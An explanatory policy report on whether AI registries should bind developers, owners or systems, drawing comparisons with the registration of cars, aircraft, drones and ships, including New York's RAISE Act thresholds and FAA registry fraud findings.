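# Whether AI Registries Should Bind Developers, Owners or Systems

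## What a registry records, whom it binds and whom it punishes

An AI registry is an official list on which a company, a model, a computer chip or an AI agent must appear, usually before anyone may lawfully build, sell or use it. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) traces the history of registries from ancient China, where the Qin dynasty imposed surnames from the fourth century BCE, through land records, guilds and chartered companies to the cars, pesticides and securities offerings that American authorities register today. The few registries for AI are recent. China has them for algorithms and chatbots, and New York has opened a portal where the largest AI developers must register by 1 January 2027, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. Legislators and scholars disagree about what an AI registry should contain, and the disagreement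 tends to be over whether to bind developers, owners or systems.

Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, says registration has two purposes. It makes people and things visible to the state, which cannot tax or regulate what it does not know about. It also makes it possible to sue registered parties, since a plaintiff needs a defendant's name and an address for delivering court papers.

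Company registration is the clearest example of the second purpose. McKernon, Glasser and colleagues explain in *AI Model Registries* (2024) that a registering company must name someone authorized to accept legal papers on its behalf. A customer with a grievance can then sue without first finding out who the shareholders are.

### Registration, licensing, incident reporting and publication

Registration requires someone to tell the state that a thing exists and to supply certain facts about it. The official who receives the filing does not have to decide whether the thing is safe enough, as they would before granting a licence. *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a Stanford policy brief by Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2023), defines licensing as government approval that a person must obtain before developing or deploying AI, often by meeting set criteria or showing competence.

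A registry is easier to set up than a licensing regime. Guha and colleagues argue that licensing would need a dedicated agency, clear eligibility criteria and standards for testing models before release, which a government would take months or years to establish. A registry can start with a form, a database and some staff who understand the submissions. In the same brief, however, Guha and colleagues warn that registration also depends on a workable definition of which models count. In the United States, a licence for AI models would also face constitutional challenge. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, assess such a licence under the First Amendment, administrative law and the Fourteenth Amendment, and conclude that free-speech law may give models some protection but does not rule out regulation.

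The main proposals for model registries do not include mandatory standards. McKernon and colleagues want developers to report mostly information they already have, and would not require a license. Hadfield's similar proposal would have developers state how much computing and data went into a model, what tests they ran and what they know of its risks, with penalties for fraud or omissions. A developer could still register a model with alarming test results if it reported them.

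Registration becomes harder to distinguish from licensing once officials can remove a model from the registry. Hadfield would let them suspend a model's registration when serious enough risks came to light, and customers would then have to stop using the model. Officials would need grounds for a suspension, and those grounds are standards even if nobody wrote them down in advance. A registry with this power is therefore something like a licence that everyone receives by default and can later lose. It is more than "just a registry", but still much lighter than requiring approval before release.

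Incident reporting requires a developer to tell the authorities when something has gone wrong, such as the theft of its model, and the duty can fall on companies that never have to register. New York's RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education) requires developers of the most heavily trained models to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or 24 in some cases, but only the large developers among them must register. Guha and colleagues see light registration as a complement to incident reports, because once a fault turns up in one model, a regulator can use the register to work out which other models might share it.

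A developer that publishes a safety report informs the public as well as the government, but if it publishes voluntarily, it chooses what to leave out. Hadfield observes that governments and most academics know about the leading models largely through what companies have chosen to disclose. Her registry would not make the rest public, since developers would file in confidence with the government, much as they file tax returns. A country can therefore have a full registry or extensive publication without the other.

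### Three choices inside one question

"Developers, owners or systems?" reads like one question with three answers. It runs together three questions, and each of them has several answers:

- What does an **entry** describe? It might be a company, a model, a chip, a training run or an agent.
- Who is the **duty-bearer**, the person who must register and keep the entry true?
- Who or what is the **sanction target**, on which the penalty for a breach falls?

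Lawmakers have chosen to register different things, such as organisations, products or substances, even for similar hazards. McKernon and colleagues describe three registries of dangerous materials. The US Federal Select Agent Program, which covers listed pathogens and toxins, keeps a database of the organisations that handle them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission oversees a registry of products that contain nuclear material. The European Union's REACH regulation has a registry of chemical substances and requires firms to register those they make or import in quantities above one tonne a year.

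Within a single regime, the three choices can also fall on different people or things, as British car registration shows. The entry describes the car, but the duties fall on its registered keeper, who is normally the regular user and need not be the owner. *Registering as a car’s keeper doesn’t automatically mean you don’t own it*, which the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact wrote to correct a claim on Facebook, explains that the registration document does not prove ownership. When a driver buys a car on hire purchase, for example, the finance company owns it until the driver has paid off the agreement, but the driver is normally the registered keeper from the start.

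Section 31A of the *Vehicle Excise and Registration Act 1994* makes the person in whose name a car is registered guilty of an offence if the car is "unlicensed", a term that in this Act concerns vehicle tax, not the car's safety or the driver's skill. It is also an offence to be the keeper of an uninsured car. The Driver and Vehicle Licensing Agency (DVLA) finds uninsured cars by comparing its register with the insurers' database, so no police officer has to see the car on the road. The fixed penalty is £100, according to DVLA, and a court can raise it to £1,000.

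The authorities can also act against the car, by clamping an untaxed vehicle or impounding it on the spot. The government's guidance, *Get a clamped or impounded vehicle released*, requires whoever wants it back to pay a fee and prove that the tax is paid. DVLA's *vehicle enforcement policy* also requires proof of identity and address, which usefully gives the authorities the name and address of whoever claims the car. But clamping or impounding a car can also hurt someone who did nothing wrong. If a hire-purchase customer forgets the tax, the hire-purchase company can have its property impounded even though the customer is the keeper and the company has broken no keeper's duty.

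Some rival proposals for AI registries look more alike once these three choices are separated. The registry that McKernon and colleagues propose would record models and bind their developers, who would have to register each model before deployment and revisit the entry twice a year. Developers would also be the main target of sanctions, through fines set as a percentage of their annual turnover. Businesses that use a model would have to verify that it is registered. The proposal could accurately be called either a registry of systems or a registry that binds developers.

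### Models, agents and compute

"The AI" can refer to several different things. A **model** is a large neural network, which turns an input such as a question into numbers, performs a vast number of additions and multiplications on them, and turns the result into an output such as an answer. Its **weights** are the stored numbers that determine those operations. In a **training run**, a computer sets the weights by adjusting them repeatedly, through trial and error on a large body of data, until the model does its task well. The finished weights are a file, and anyone who has it can make a copy that works as well as the original, which makes comparisons with cars less apt.

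A **system**, such as a chatbot service, is one or more models plus the software, tools and hardware they act through. An **agent** is a system that takes fairly general instructions, makes a plan and carries it out with tools, for instance by sending emails, signing contracts or setting up a website. One model can be part of many systems, and one customer can start a large number of agents from a single copy of the weights and shut them down the same day. A registry of agents would therefore have millions of entries, compared with perhaps a few dozen for a registry of developers.

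**Compute** means either the chips that train and run models or the amount of calculation they do. The amount is measured in **FLOP**, or floating-point operations, such as adding or multiplying two decimal numbers. (FLOP per second, often written FLOPS, measures a chip's speed.) The most important figure in current American law is 10^26 operations. A chip performing 10^15 operations per second would need more than 3,000 years to do that many, and ten thousand such chips running nonstop would need about 116 days.

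New York's law covers "frontier models", which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The count includes any fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) the developer does later. California's law has the same thresholds, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*.

New York registers companies, and only those that are "large frontier developers", meaning developers whose revenue, with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. The amount of training determines how a model is classified, and the model's classification and the revenue test together determine which company must register. Crossing the training threshold does not make a model unlawful or, by itself, require anyone to register.

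### Two senses of binding a system

People who want a registry to bind the AI system may mean either of two things. One is a condition attached to the model, so that nobody may use it unless it is registered. Only humans and companies then have to obey the rule. Clamping an untaxed car works the same way, because it stops people from driving the car without placing any duty on the car itself.

Under Hadfield's proposal for registering models, commercial buyers would have to check that a model has a valid registration, much as employers check that a recruit may lawfully work in the country. She suggests that software might repeat the check every time a customer's program calls the model. If officials suspended the registration, lawful use could stop quickly without the model needing to understand the law.

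The other sense is that the AI system itself owes the duty, as a legal person. A legal person can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Companies already have this status, and Hadfield traces it to the Roman Republic, where municipalities and voluntary associations could hold property in their own right. She thinks there is a reasonable chance that markets full of autonomous agents will need something similar because, as with companies, tracing every transaction back to the individuals behind it is expensive. To be worth suing, a registered agent would also need assets or insurance from which to pay. AI agents are not yet legal persons, and Hadfield presents the change as a deliberate choice for lawmakers. Registration would help them carry out that choice, but would not by itself make an agent a legal person.

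The two senses lead to different defendants. If an unregistered model does damage under a conditional rule, the injured party would sue the person or company that trained, supplied or used it. If an agent is a legal person, the injured party can sue the agent, and whether the people behind it must also pay depends on how the legislature has defined its status. Someone could consistently favour the strictest possible condition on using models and oppose legal personhood for any of them, perhaps because personhood could shield the people behind an agent from liability.

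### Lab, Host, Buyer and Operator

A hypothetical case shows the different parties involved. Lab trains a model with 2×10^26 FLOP, twice the New York threshold, on chips that belong to Host, a data-centre company. Lab sells a copy of the weights to Buyer, which builds a service on it. One of Buyer's customers, Operator, uses the service to run agents that order goods and answer customers' emails.

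| Registry of | Entry | Who must register |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Lab | Lab (in New York, only if its revenue is above $500 million) |
| Models | The model that Lab trained | Lab |
| Chips | Host's chips | Host |
| Training runs | The run of 2×10^26 FLOP | Lab, or Host as supplier of the chips |
| Agents | Each agent that Operator runs | Operator, or another party that the law makes answerable for the agent |

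"Owner" is the least settled word in the original question. Host owns the chips and Buyer owns a copy of the weights, so a rule that "binds the owner" could mean either of them. Buyer has no row in the table, although it holds a complete working copy of the model. Under a buyer's duty to check, Buyer would not have to register the model, but it would face a penalty for using one that Lab had failed to register.

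If one of Operator's agents orders a lorryload of furniture and nobody pays, the supplier needs to know whom to sue. A registry of developers would list Lab, which sold a file to Buyer and may never have heard of Operator. A registry of chips would list Host, which may have had no part in anything since the training run ended. Only a registry of agents would give the supplier Operator's name and address. A health official who wants to know whether any model on the market could help someone make a pathogen would instead need the results of Lab's safety tests, and she would look for them in a registry of models.

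## How aircraft and drones are registered

Aviation authorities keep two kinds of registry. For a plane or helicopter with a pilot on board, the entry describes the aircraft, which the owner must register. For a small drone, the entry often describes the person who flies it or is responsible for it, and the authority may have no separate record of the drone. Because the same agencies keep both kinds of registry, comparing the two helps to explain when it is better for a government to register machines and when to register people.

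### One aircraft, one nationality

The Chicago Convention of 1944, a civil aviation treaty published by ICAO, the United Nations' aviation agency, sets the basic rules for registering crewed aircraft. An aircraft has the nationality of the state that registers it (Article 17). Its registration can move from one state to another, but it cannot be validly registered in two states at once (Article 18, restated in Abeyratne (2014), *Article 18 Dual Registration*). Each state makes its own rules about who may register an aircraft (Article 19). Aircraft that fly abroad must display their nationality and registration marks (Article 20), and if another member state asks who owns an aircraft, the state that registered it must answer (Article 21).

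An aircraft's nationality determines which government must supervise it. The state of registry certifies that the plane is airworthy and that its crew are qualified, wherever it flies. This is awkward when the owner and the airline are in different countries. If an Irish company leases a jet to a Brazilian airline, Irish officials are responsible for a plane that may never land in Ireland. Article 83 bis, in force since 1997, lets the two governments agree to transfer some of these duties to the country where the operator has its main place of business. Under such an agreement, the jet stays on the Irish register but Brazilian inspectors check it.

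Governments do not always respect the rule against double registration. *FAA Needs to Better Prevent, Detect, and Respond to Fraud and Abuse* (2020), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, describes an American-registered plane that Panama seized in 2010 on drug-trafficking charges. Panama's aviation authority painted a Panamanian number on the plane and flew it for about a year, until it crashed. The authority never asked the United States to deregister the plane, and officials at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which keeps the American aircraft register, thought the new registration was probably invalid. The FAA wrote several times to the owner listed on its register, using the address of the agent who accepted legal papers for the owner's business, but the agent refused every letter.

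### The owner registers, but the certificate does not prove ownership

With a few exceptions, nobody may operate an unregistered aircraft in the United States (section 44101 of Title 49 of the U.S. Code). Section 44102 limits registration to aircraft that no other country has registered and that have an eligible owner, such as an American citizen, a permanent resident or a government body. A company counts as a citizen only if Americans control it, hold at least 75 percent of the votes, and make up two-thirds of its directors and other managing officers, and its president is American. A company that fails this test can still register an aircraft if it is organised under American law and bases and mainly uses the aircraft in the United States.

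Only the owner of an aircraft may apply to register it, by sending the FAA a form, a bill of sale or other evidence of ownership, and $5. The fee has not changed since 1964, and GAO calculated that inflation alone would have raised it to $41 by 2019. A certificate lasts seven years, up from three before 2023. The register listed 294,221 aircraft in 2018.

The FAA certifies pilots, mechanics and airlines separately from registering aircraft, so a pilot's loss of her licence doesn't affect the registration of the plane she flew. The aircraft register also leaves out operators, and GAO calls it "an owner registry". The FAA gets information about operators from the owner, who must keep up-to-date records of who is operating the aircraft and where. It expects certain owners to answer within five business days when asked who was flying on a particular date.

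As with British cars, registering an aircraft does not prove ownership, even though only owners may apply. Under section 44103 of the U.S. Code (2014), a registration certificate is conclusive evidence of an aircraft's nationality for international purposes, but is not evidence of ownership when ownership is in dispute. Section 44110 allows the FAA to endorse ownership information on certificates, but the agency has chosen not to, according to its *Part 47—Aircraft Registration*. The FAA sees only the papers an applicant sends and has no procedure for hearing a rival claim.

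GAO describes a fraud that shows why lenders should take this rule seriously. An aircraft broker forged signatures on bills of sale and registration applications for more than 20 planes that belonged to other people. The FAA accepted his word and issued certificates, which he used to support a $3 million bank loan for his failing business. The bank discovered the fraud more than a year later. One of the real owners told investigators that he could not fly his plane for two years because it was registered in the broker's name.

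### Lessors, liens and forfeiture

The registered owner of an aircraft is not necessarily liable when it crashes. Under Section 44112 of Title 49, an owner, a lender or a company that leases out an aircraft for at least 30 days is liable for injury, death or damage only while it has actual possession or operational control of the aircraft. A bank can therefore finance an airliner without being liable for accidents that happen while an airline has possession and control of it.

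Congress had to amend the section in 2018 to make this protection dependable, deleting the words "on land or water". In *Vreeland v. Ferrer* (2011), the Supreme Court of Florida had read those words as limiting the protection to harm to people and property on the ground. A passenger had died in a leased plane, and the court allowed a claim against the leasing company to go ahead under Florida law, which holds the owner of a dangerous machine responsible for harm caused by anyone using it with permission. A lessor that owns the plane must still register it and keep track of the operator.

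People and companies that break aviation rules can be fined under section 46301. If the violation is by the aircraft's owner or the person in command, section 46304 also places a lien on the aircraft, which is a claim against it that lasts until the fine is paid. The government can then sue the person, the aircraft or both under section 46305, using a procedure modelled on the one for arresting ships. An owner's aircraft can therefore be subject to a lien for a pilot's violation even if the owner was not on board.

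The government hardly ever uses the lien. Under FAA policy, officials seize an aircraft over an unpaid fine only in rare cases, after considering the size of the debt, any continuing safety violations and whether everything else has failed to stop the aircraft. FAA officials told GAO they knew of no recent example.

The criminal provisions are harsher. Section 46306, which covers aircraft not used to provide air transport to the public, makes it a crime to forge a registration certificate, to obtain one by lying, or to fly an aircraft knowing that it is unregistered. The maximum sentence is three years in prison, or five if the offence is connected with carrying drugs. Drug-enforcement and customs officials can have the aircraft forfeited even if prosecutors charge nobody. To convict, however, prosecutors must prove that the defendant acted knowingly and wilfully. Justice Department officials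 told GAO that in registration cases they usually return the plane as part of a plea deal, once the owner has corrected the registration.

Seizure for other crimes, such as drug trafficking and money laundering, is more common. Homeland Security agencies seized 163 aircraft between fiscal years 2010 and 2018, returned about 30 percent to their owners and sold about another 30 percent. Justice Department records list 139 aircraft forfeited in roughly the same period, some of them replaced by cash. These totals include some cases involving registration offences. Storing and maintaining a seized plane is expensive, and officials told GAO that the cost affects whether they seize one.

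The FAA can also revoke a registration, which grounds the aircraft without anyone having to store it. GAO counted only 51 revocations and one suspension between 2010 and 2018, on a register of nearly 300,000 aircraft. More than 40 of these actions concerned a single company that was not a valid corporation under state law, and roughly ten concerned other owners. FAA officials said most owners correct a violation once they hear about it. Some of the agency's investigators disliked relying on corrections, because an owner who had lied on the original form could escape any penalty by fixing the paperwork.

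In a much larger action in January 2026, the agency told Southern Aircraft Consultancy Inc., which held aircraft in trust for American and foreign clients, that all its registration certificates were invalid because it had not met the citizenship rules when it applied (FAA, 2026). The company had 21 days to surrender the certificates, and its clients' aircraft had to stop flying immediately. Mondaq's *FAA Orders Surrender Of Aircraft Registration Certificates Issued To Southern Aircraft Consultancy* (2026) reported that the order potentially affected more than 800 aircraft.

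The trustee had broken the rule, but most of the inconvenience fell on other people. A client could reregister for $5 and fly within the United States while the FAA considered the application. If the plane was abroad, it had to stay on the ground until the FAA confirmed the new registration. Mondaq also warned lenders that their collateral might be grounded, and operators that flying anyway could void their insurance. Because so many contracts depend on registration, cancelling it is a powerful sanction, but one that is hard to limit to the person who broke the rule.

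### Hidden owners

The weakest part of the American register is its information about owners. GAO found that the FAA generally checked that an application was complete and signed, then accepted the information in it. The agency did not ask for a date of birth or driving licence number, and did not verify identity. One applicant registered a plane to a limited liability company whose two members were "John Doe" and a man whose identity the applicant had stolen. The plane stayed on the register for about a year, until investigators looking into American-registered aircraft abroad contacted the man and learned that he had never owned an aircraft.

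Many registered owners are real but have little to do with the plane. A foreigner who cannot register an aircraft directly may transfer legal title to an American trustee, who then registers it as the owner. This arrangement, called a noncitizen trust, is lawful as long as foreigners hold no more than 25 percent of the power to direct the trustee, although they may receive most or all of the economic benefit. GAO counted about 3,300 aircraft in noncitizen trusts in 2018. It also counted 54,549 owned by LLCs, about 4,200 owned by companies that used a trust to give Americans enough of their voting power to qualify, and about 2,300 owned by likely shell companies. These categories overlap, and GAO stresses that such structures have ordinary uses in business and tax planning.

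According to the Senate Caucus on International Narcotics Control's *Criminal Exploitation of the Federal Aviation Administration Registry* (2024), an illicit aircraft brokering trade has developed around the drug cartels and exploits gaps in the registration process. In a case that GAO describes, an American corporation bought a plane for entities with ties to the Sinaloa Cartel and registered it as its own. A law-enforcement agency that already knew of the scheme seized the plane shortly after the final payment.

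Reporters for a Dallas television station found in 2019 that Onalaska, a Texas town of 3,000 people with no airport, had more registered planes than Seattle or New York City (WFAA, *Broken Trust*, 2024). More than 1,000 of them were registered to two post office boxes through a trust company, Aircraft Guaranty Corp. The reports led to a federal investigation, and in 2023 the company's owner was convicted at trial on drug-smuggling charges.

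GAO also tested the data and found that about 25,000 registrants' addresses, or 9 percent, did not match a valid address in postal records. More than 2,000 entries gave only a mail drop, contrary to FAA rules, and one agent's address appeared on more than 3,220 registrations. About 17,000 registrations had at least one of five warning signs, such as a hidden ownership structure or an address in a country known for money laundering. These entries merit a closer look, but their number is not an estimate of fraud. GAO examined 20 of these registrations closely and found no further signs of risk apart from sanctions cases it already knew about.

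An inspection gives a better idea of how badly compliance can fail, though only among aircraft already under suspicion. In 2016 and 2017, American officials examined 81 American-registered aircraft in Guatemala at the Guatemalan government's request. They found more than 25 registration violations and numerous safety violations. Local authorities seized eight aircraft and over 400 kilograms of cocaine.

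### What the FAA has changed since 2020

The FAA agreed with all 15 of GAO's recommendations and had carried out four by December 2025, according to GAO's published follow-up notes. The FAA had assessed the risk of fraud (which closed two recommendations), written a strategy for dealing with it, and made its files on trusts and company officers searchable. The other 11 remained open, including those on verifying applicants and recording the people who ultimately own a plane.

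An online registration system that the FAA launched in December 2022 sends applicants' details to an outside service for checking, but as of March 2023 it permanently kept only an individual's name, address and statement of citizenship. Congress made the recommendations a legal requirement in May 2024. At the end of 2025 the FAA was still considering the rule that would let it collect and keep more information. Shea (2024), answering for GAO in *Questions for the Record from Senator Charles E. Grassley*, said that self-certification was not enough.

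AVweb's *FAA Proposes Requiring Electronic Payments for Fees and Penalties* (2026) reports that the FAA proposed in November 2026 to stop accepting cheques and cash for registration. The agency expects the change to save about $100,000 a year.

One reason for the delay is that the $5 fee does not cover the cost of processing an application, let alone investigating one. Another is privacy. Congress told the FAA in 1988 to collect driving licence and tax numbers, but the agency declined in 2005, reasoning that it would then have to restrict access to records that people buying and selling planes rely on. Privacy was still a concern in August 2026, when pilots' organisations asked the FAA to limit the distribution of owners' personal details (Ryan, *Pilot Groups Press FAA On Aircraft Registry Data*, 2026).

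Later the same month, the Treasury stopped requiring American companies to report their ultimate owners to it, according to *Treasury Ends Reporting Requirement For U.S. Aircraft LLCs* (Ryan, 2026). An investigator who finds an LLC on the aircraft register can no longer count on a Treasury filing to learn who ultimately owns the company.

### Registering drone flyers

The first American attempt to register hobby drones failed in court. In December 2015 the FAA began requiring hobbyists to register before flying a drone or model aircraft heavier than 250 grams outdoors. John Taylor, a model aircraft enthusiast, sued, citing a 2012 act of Congress that barred the FAA from making "any rule or regulation regarding a model aircraft". The FAA argued that it had made no new rule because the law had always required aircraft to be registered, and it was only starting to enforce that requirement for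 models. In *Taylor v. Huerta* (2017), a federal appeals court in Washington disagreed and struck down the requirement for model aircraft.

In December 2017, about seven months after Taylor's victory, Congress restored the registration rule in a defence spending law. The following year it repealed the 2012 ban. Congress could reverse the result by statute because the court had relied on the wording of the 2012 ban and had not held that hobbyists have any right to fly unregistered.

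American law now registers the same drone differently depending on why someone flies it. A person who flies only for fun gets one registration number and marks it on every drone they own. Someone who flies for work, under rules known as Part 107, must register each drone separately. Drones of 55 pounds (25 kilograms) or more go through the same registration process as crewed aircraft.

The European Union mostly registers drone operators. Article 14 of Regulation 2019/947 requires operators to register in the country where they live or have their main place of business, and to display their registration number on every drone they use. Owners must register an individual drone only if its design needs certification, as it would for carrying passengers. Like a plane, such a drone cannot be on two countries' registers at once.

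| Regime | Entry | When registration is required | Fee and renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, recreational | The flyer, with one number for all drones | Drone weighs more than 250 g | $5 every three years |
| US, Part 107 | Each drone | Any weight below 55 lb | $5 per drone every three years |
| EU | The operator, and each certified drone | Drone weighs 250 g or more, or has a camera and is not a toy; also for higher-risk flights | Set by each country |
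| UK, Operator ID | The person responsible for the drone | Drone weighs 250 g or more, or 100 g or more with a camera | About £12 in 2025, every year |
| UK, Flyer ID | The person flying | Drone weighs 100 g or more | Free, every five years |

The United Kingdom distinguishes a drone's operator from its flyer, two roles that other countries tend to merge. The operator, usually the owner, is responsible for the drone and holds an Operator ID. The flyer holds a Flyer ID, which requires passing an online theory test. A father may hold the Operator ID for a drone that his daughter flies with her own Flyer ID. Only the Operator ID is registration in the strict sense, because the Flyer ID depends on a test and is therefore a very light licence.

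In January 2026 the UK lowered the weight at which someone needs a Flyer ID from 250 grams to 100, so the requirement now covers some of the most popular drones. According to the Civil Aviation Authority's *Getting what you need to fly legally*, a drone between 100 and 250 grams requires both a Flyer ID and an Operator ID if it has a camera, but only a Flyer ID if it does not. Below 100 grams, neither is compulsory. The camera matters because a very light drone is unlikely to injure anybody but can still film a neighbour's garden.

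Penalties for not registering a drone fall on people, and the maximums can be severe. The FAA has warned drone owners of civil fines of up to $27,500, and of criminal fines of up to $250,000 and three years in prison. Giving false information about a private jet carries the same maximum prison term. Since 2024 the FAA has also been able to seek up to $75,000 per violation from people who fly drones unsafely or without authorisation. Britain set a lower maximum fine of £1,000 when it introduced registration in 2019. EU countries set their own penalties.

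Compliance is hard to measure because a register of flyers omits people who never registered. The CAA's *Regulator calls on new and existing drone users to learn new rules* estimates that the 2026 change could affect up to 500,000 people. This is an estimate of how many people might need to take the test and doesn't show how many have taken it.

### Remote ID

A registration number on a drone is of little use to someone 100 metres below it. Remote ID is meant to solve this by making the drone broadcast an identity while it flies. TechRadar's *UK drone laws just changed* compares it to a digital licence plate and says that a British drone transmits its serial number, its position and the operator's ID, but no other personal information.

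American drones broadcast a serial number or a temporary session number, along with the drone's location and, in most cases, the pilot's. A drone with an add-on transmitter broadcasts its take-off point instead of the pilot's location. A police officer with a suitable receiver can use the signal to find the pilot or, if the pilot has gone, ask the FAA to match the number with a name and address. The public can also receive the signal, but the FAA does not give them the name. In *RaceDayQuads v. FAA* (2022), the appeals court that had decided Taylor's case upheld the Remote ID rule, which requires these broadcasts, against a claim that it amounted to an unlawful search.

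For Remote ID to work, the authority has to know which drone belongs to whom. American hobbyists still have a single registration number, but they must now list the serial number of each drone or add-on device that broadcasts Remote ID. British rules also require drones to be linked to an operator's registration, according to the CAA's *Remote ID*. Registers that began as lists of people have therefore started to list machines too.

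In Britain, the requirement has applied to five drone classes since January 2026. From January 2028 it will extend to others, including drones of 100 grams or more in the lightest class, UK0. The system cannot detect a homemade drone with no transmitter. Even a working broadcast identifies only the registered operator, who may have lent the drone to a friend, so someone still has to find out who was flying it.

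### Costly machines and cheap ones

Governments tend to register the machine when it is expensive, lasts for decades and often has an owner who does not operate it. A plane may pass through several owners and airlines, banks lend against it, and inspectors need to trace its history, so it makes sense for its registry entry to follow the plane. A plane is also worth enough to serve as security for a fine, and cancelling its registration can stop a valuable business.

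A typical hobby drone, by contrast, may cost a few hundred pounds, break within a year and belong to someone who owns three more. Registering each drone separately would create a lot of paperwork for little benefit, and seizing one would be a weak penalty for an owner who can order a replacement the same day. Registering the person is cheaper and gives the authority someone to educate or fine.

Whether a machine is registered individually depends on its use and the harm it could do, as well as on price and numbers. The United States registers even a cheap drone individually if a business flies it, and Europe registers a drone individually if its design needs certification. Even for a valuable machine, an individual entry may not lead to a responsible person, since the American aircraft register can describe a plane perfectly but list a post office box as the owner's address.

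Of the things an AI registry might list, data-centre chips are most like aircraft, because they are expensive physical objects that one company often owns and another uses. AI agents are more like drones. A trained model is harder to compare to either, since it can cost hundreds of millions of dollars to make and almost nothing to copy.

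## How ships, cars, medical devices and firearms are registered

Outside aviation, courts and officials have ways to act even when an address in a register is wrong. A creditor can sue a ship without knowing who owns it, and British police can require a car's keeper to tell them who was driving. American and European regulators register medical-device companies and their products separately, and either record can be used to find the other. Canada licensed gun owners and also registered their guns, but it stopped registering most guns after deciding that this was not worth the effort.

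### A number for the life of the ship

Shipowners can easily change a ship's name and flag, so the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations' shipping agency, has a scheme that gives each ship a permanent number. According to IMO's *Implementation of resolution A.1215(34)* (2026), the number stays the same when the ship's flag, name, owner or type changes. S&P Global, the data company that allocates the numbers, never reassigns a deleted number. An aircraft's registration mark, by contrast, changes when the aircraft moves to another country's register.

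The Maritime Executive's *Your Papers, Please* (2026) shows why a permanent number is useful. It describes a tanker that has had nine names, including Kiwala, Pushpa and Boracay, and has flown the flags of Hong Kong, Liberia, Gabon, Mongolia and several other places. A port official who searched only for the tanker's latest name might find none of its history.

The registered owner named on a ship's certificate has its own permanent number, and so does the company responsible for running the ship, which is often a hired manager. An investigator can therefore trace all of a ship's owners, or all the ships that one company has owned. If one company absorbs another in a merger, S&P Global freezes the absorbed company's number.

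A ship's permission to sail depends on certificates from its flag state, the country that registers it, not on its IMO number. IMO does not intend the numbering scheme to affect who is liable for a ship's debts or accidents. If two countries register the same ship, the database lists its status as "unknown".

### How to sue a ship

Suppose that a fuel supplier in Houston sells $300,000 of fuel to a tanker. The company that chartered the tanker goes bankrupt, and the owner is a shell company abroad that doesn't answer letters. American law gives the supplier a maritime lien, a claim against the ship that survives even if the owner sells it. The supplier can enforce the lien through an action against the thing, which lawyers call an action *in rem*. CustomsMobile's *Rule C. In Rem Actions* reproduces the federal procedure, which goes roughly as follows:

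1. The supplier files a sworn complaint that describes the ship and states that it is in the court's district, or will be there during the case.
2. A judge reviews the papers and, if the claim appears to qualify, orders a warrant for the ship's arrest. In an emergency the court clerk can issue the warrant without a judge, but the supplier may have to justify the hurry later.
3. A US marshal serves the warrant on the ship, which then has to stay where it is.
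4. The owner can free the ship by providing security, such as a bond, under a provision in Justia's *Rule E*. The case continues, and the supplier can collect any judgment from the security.
5. If the ship is still under arrest after 14 days, the supplier must publish a notice in a newspaper. Anyone who claims to own the ship has 14 days from the arrest to come forward, unless the court allows longer, and another 21 days to answer the complaint.
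6. If the supplier wins and nobody has provided security, the court can sell the ship. The supplier is paid from the proceeds, though crew members with unpaid wages and other creditors may come first.

The supplier never has to find the owner. The owner usually comes forward, because a ship under arrest earns nothing and the court may sell it. The Federal Court of Australia's *Admiralty and Maritime* describes this as one of the main advantages of suing a ship, because the claimant either gets security or can seek payment from the ship itself. The American rules also let the supplier sue anyone who may be liable, either in the same case or instead of suing the ship.

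The disadvantage is that an owner may have to pay for fuel that somebody else ordered. English law gives owners more protection. For a long list of claims, including those for supplies, the *Senior Courts Act 1981* allows an action against the ship only if, when the action begins, the debtor still owns the ship or has it on a demise charter (hiring the whole ship and providing the crew). The Houston supplier would probably fail this test if the bankrupt company had only hired the tanker for a few voyages. However, English courts make arrest easy for claimants who qualify. Chambers, in *Ship arrest remains a very powerful weapon*, describes a long-standing practice of not requiring these claimants to promise compensation if the arrest proves unjustified.

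Governments can also proceed against a ship to punish an offence. In 1840 the brig Malek Adhel left New York on an ordinary trading voyage to Mexico, and its captain began attacking other ships along the way. The owners had not authorised the attacks or known about them. The U.S. Supreme Court still upheld the forfeiture of the ship in *United States v. Brig Malek Adhel* (1844), though the owners kept the cargo. Justice Story reasoned that the law could treat the ship as the offender regardless of how the owner had behaved, because this was the only adequate way to suppress such attacks or compensate the victims. This rule gives owners a strong reason to choose captains carefully, but it also punishes careful owners whose captains commit offences anyway.

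### Flags of convenience and false flags

Many shipowners register their ships in a country they have little connection to, because its fees, taxes or rules suit them. This is called flying a flag of convenience, and it is legal. RUSI's *Countering Shadow Fleet Activity through Flag State Reform* gives an early example from before the United States entered the Second World War, when American ships flew Panama's flag to carry supplies to the Allies in Europe without breaking the US Neutrality Act.

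A marshal in Houston can arrest a tanker flying a flag of convenience, such as Panama's, as easily as an American one. But the flag can make the owner harder to find, and it leaves inspections to a government that may have little interest in them. If that government becomes stricter, the owner can move the ship to another register.

Arresting a ship is impossible if it stays away from ports whose courts would order the arrest, and is not enough if the claim exceeds the ship's value. Both problems are common in the "shadow fleet", a large group of mostly ageing tankers that have hidden owners and carry oil in defiance of Western sanctions. Some have insurance that turns out to be worthless, so the victims of an oil spill might have nothing to claim against except an old tanker.

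Some of these tankers fly a false flag, meaning they claim to be on a register that never admitted them. *Tackling Fraudulent Registries Together* (2026), an IMO statement reposted by The Maritime Executive, explains that criminals build convincing websites for fake registries and issue forged certificates. Some countries with no international ship registry have discovered ships claiming their nationality.

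The IMO had identified 587 falsely flagged ships of all types by late November 2026, up from 529 in April (Schuler, 2026, *IMO Identifies Nearly 600 Ships Flying False Flags as Maritime Fraud Expands*). Windward, a maritime analytics company, counted 275 tankers broadcasting the flag of a fraudulent registry in the second quarter of that year, according to 20Cube's *False flag vessel operations reach record levels in 2026* (2026). Windward also estimates that 62 percent of the roughly 430 tankers in Iran's oil trade are falsely flagged, according to The Maritime Executive's *False Flag Ops Continue to Grow in Avoidance of Sanctions*.

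The permanent number helps here because it stays the same when a ship changes its flag. IMO's *Legal Committee work on fraudulent registration of ships* describes how IMO's public database can show "false flag" in a ship's entry once a country confirms that the ship is not on its register. A dishonest crew can still paint on the number of a ship scrapped years ago.

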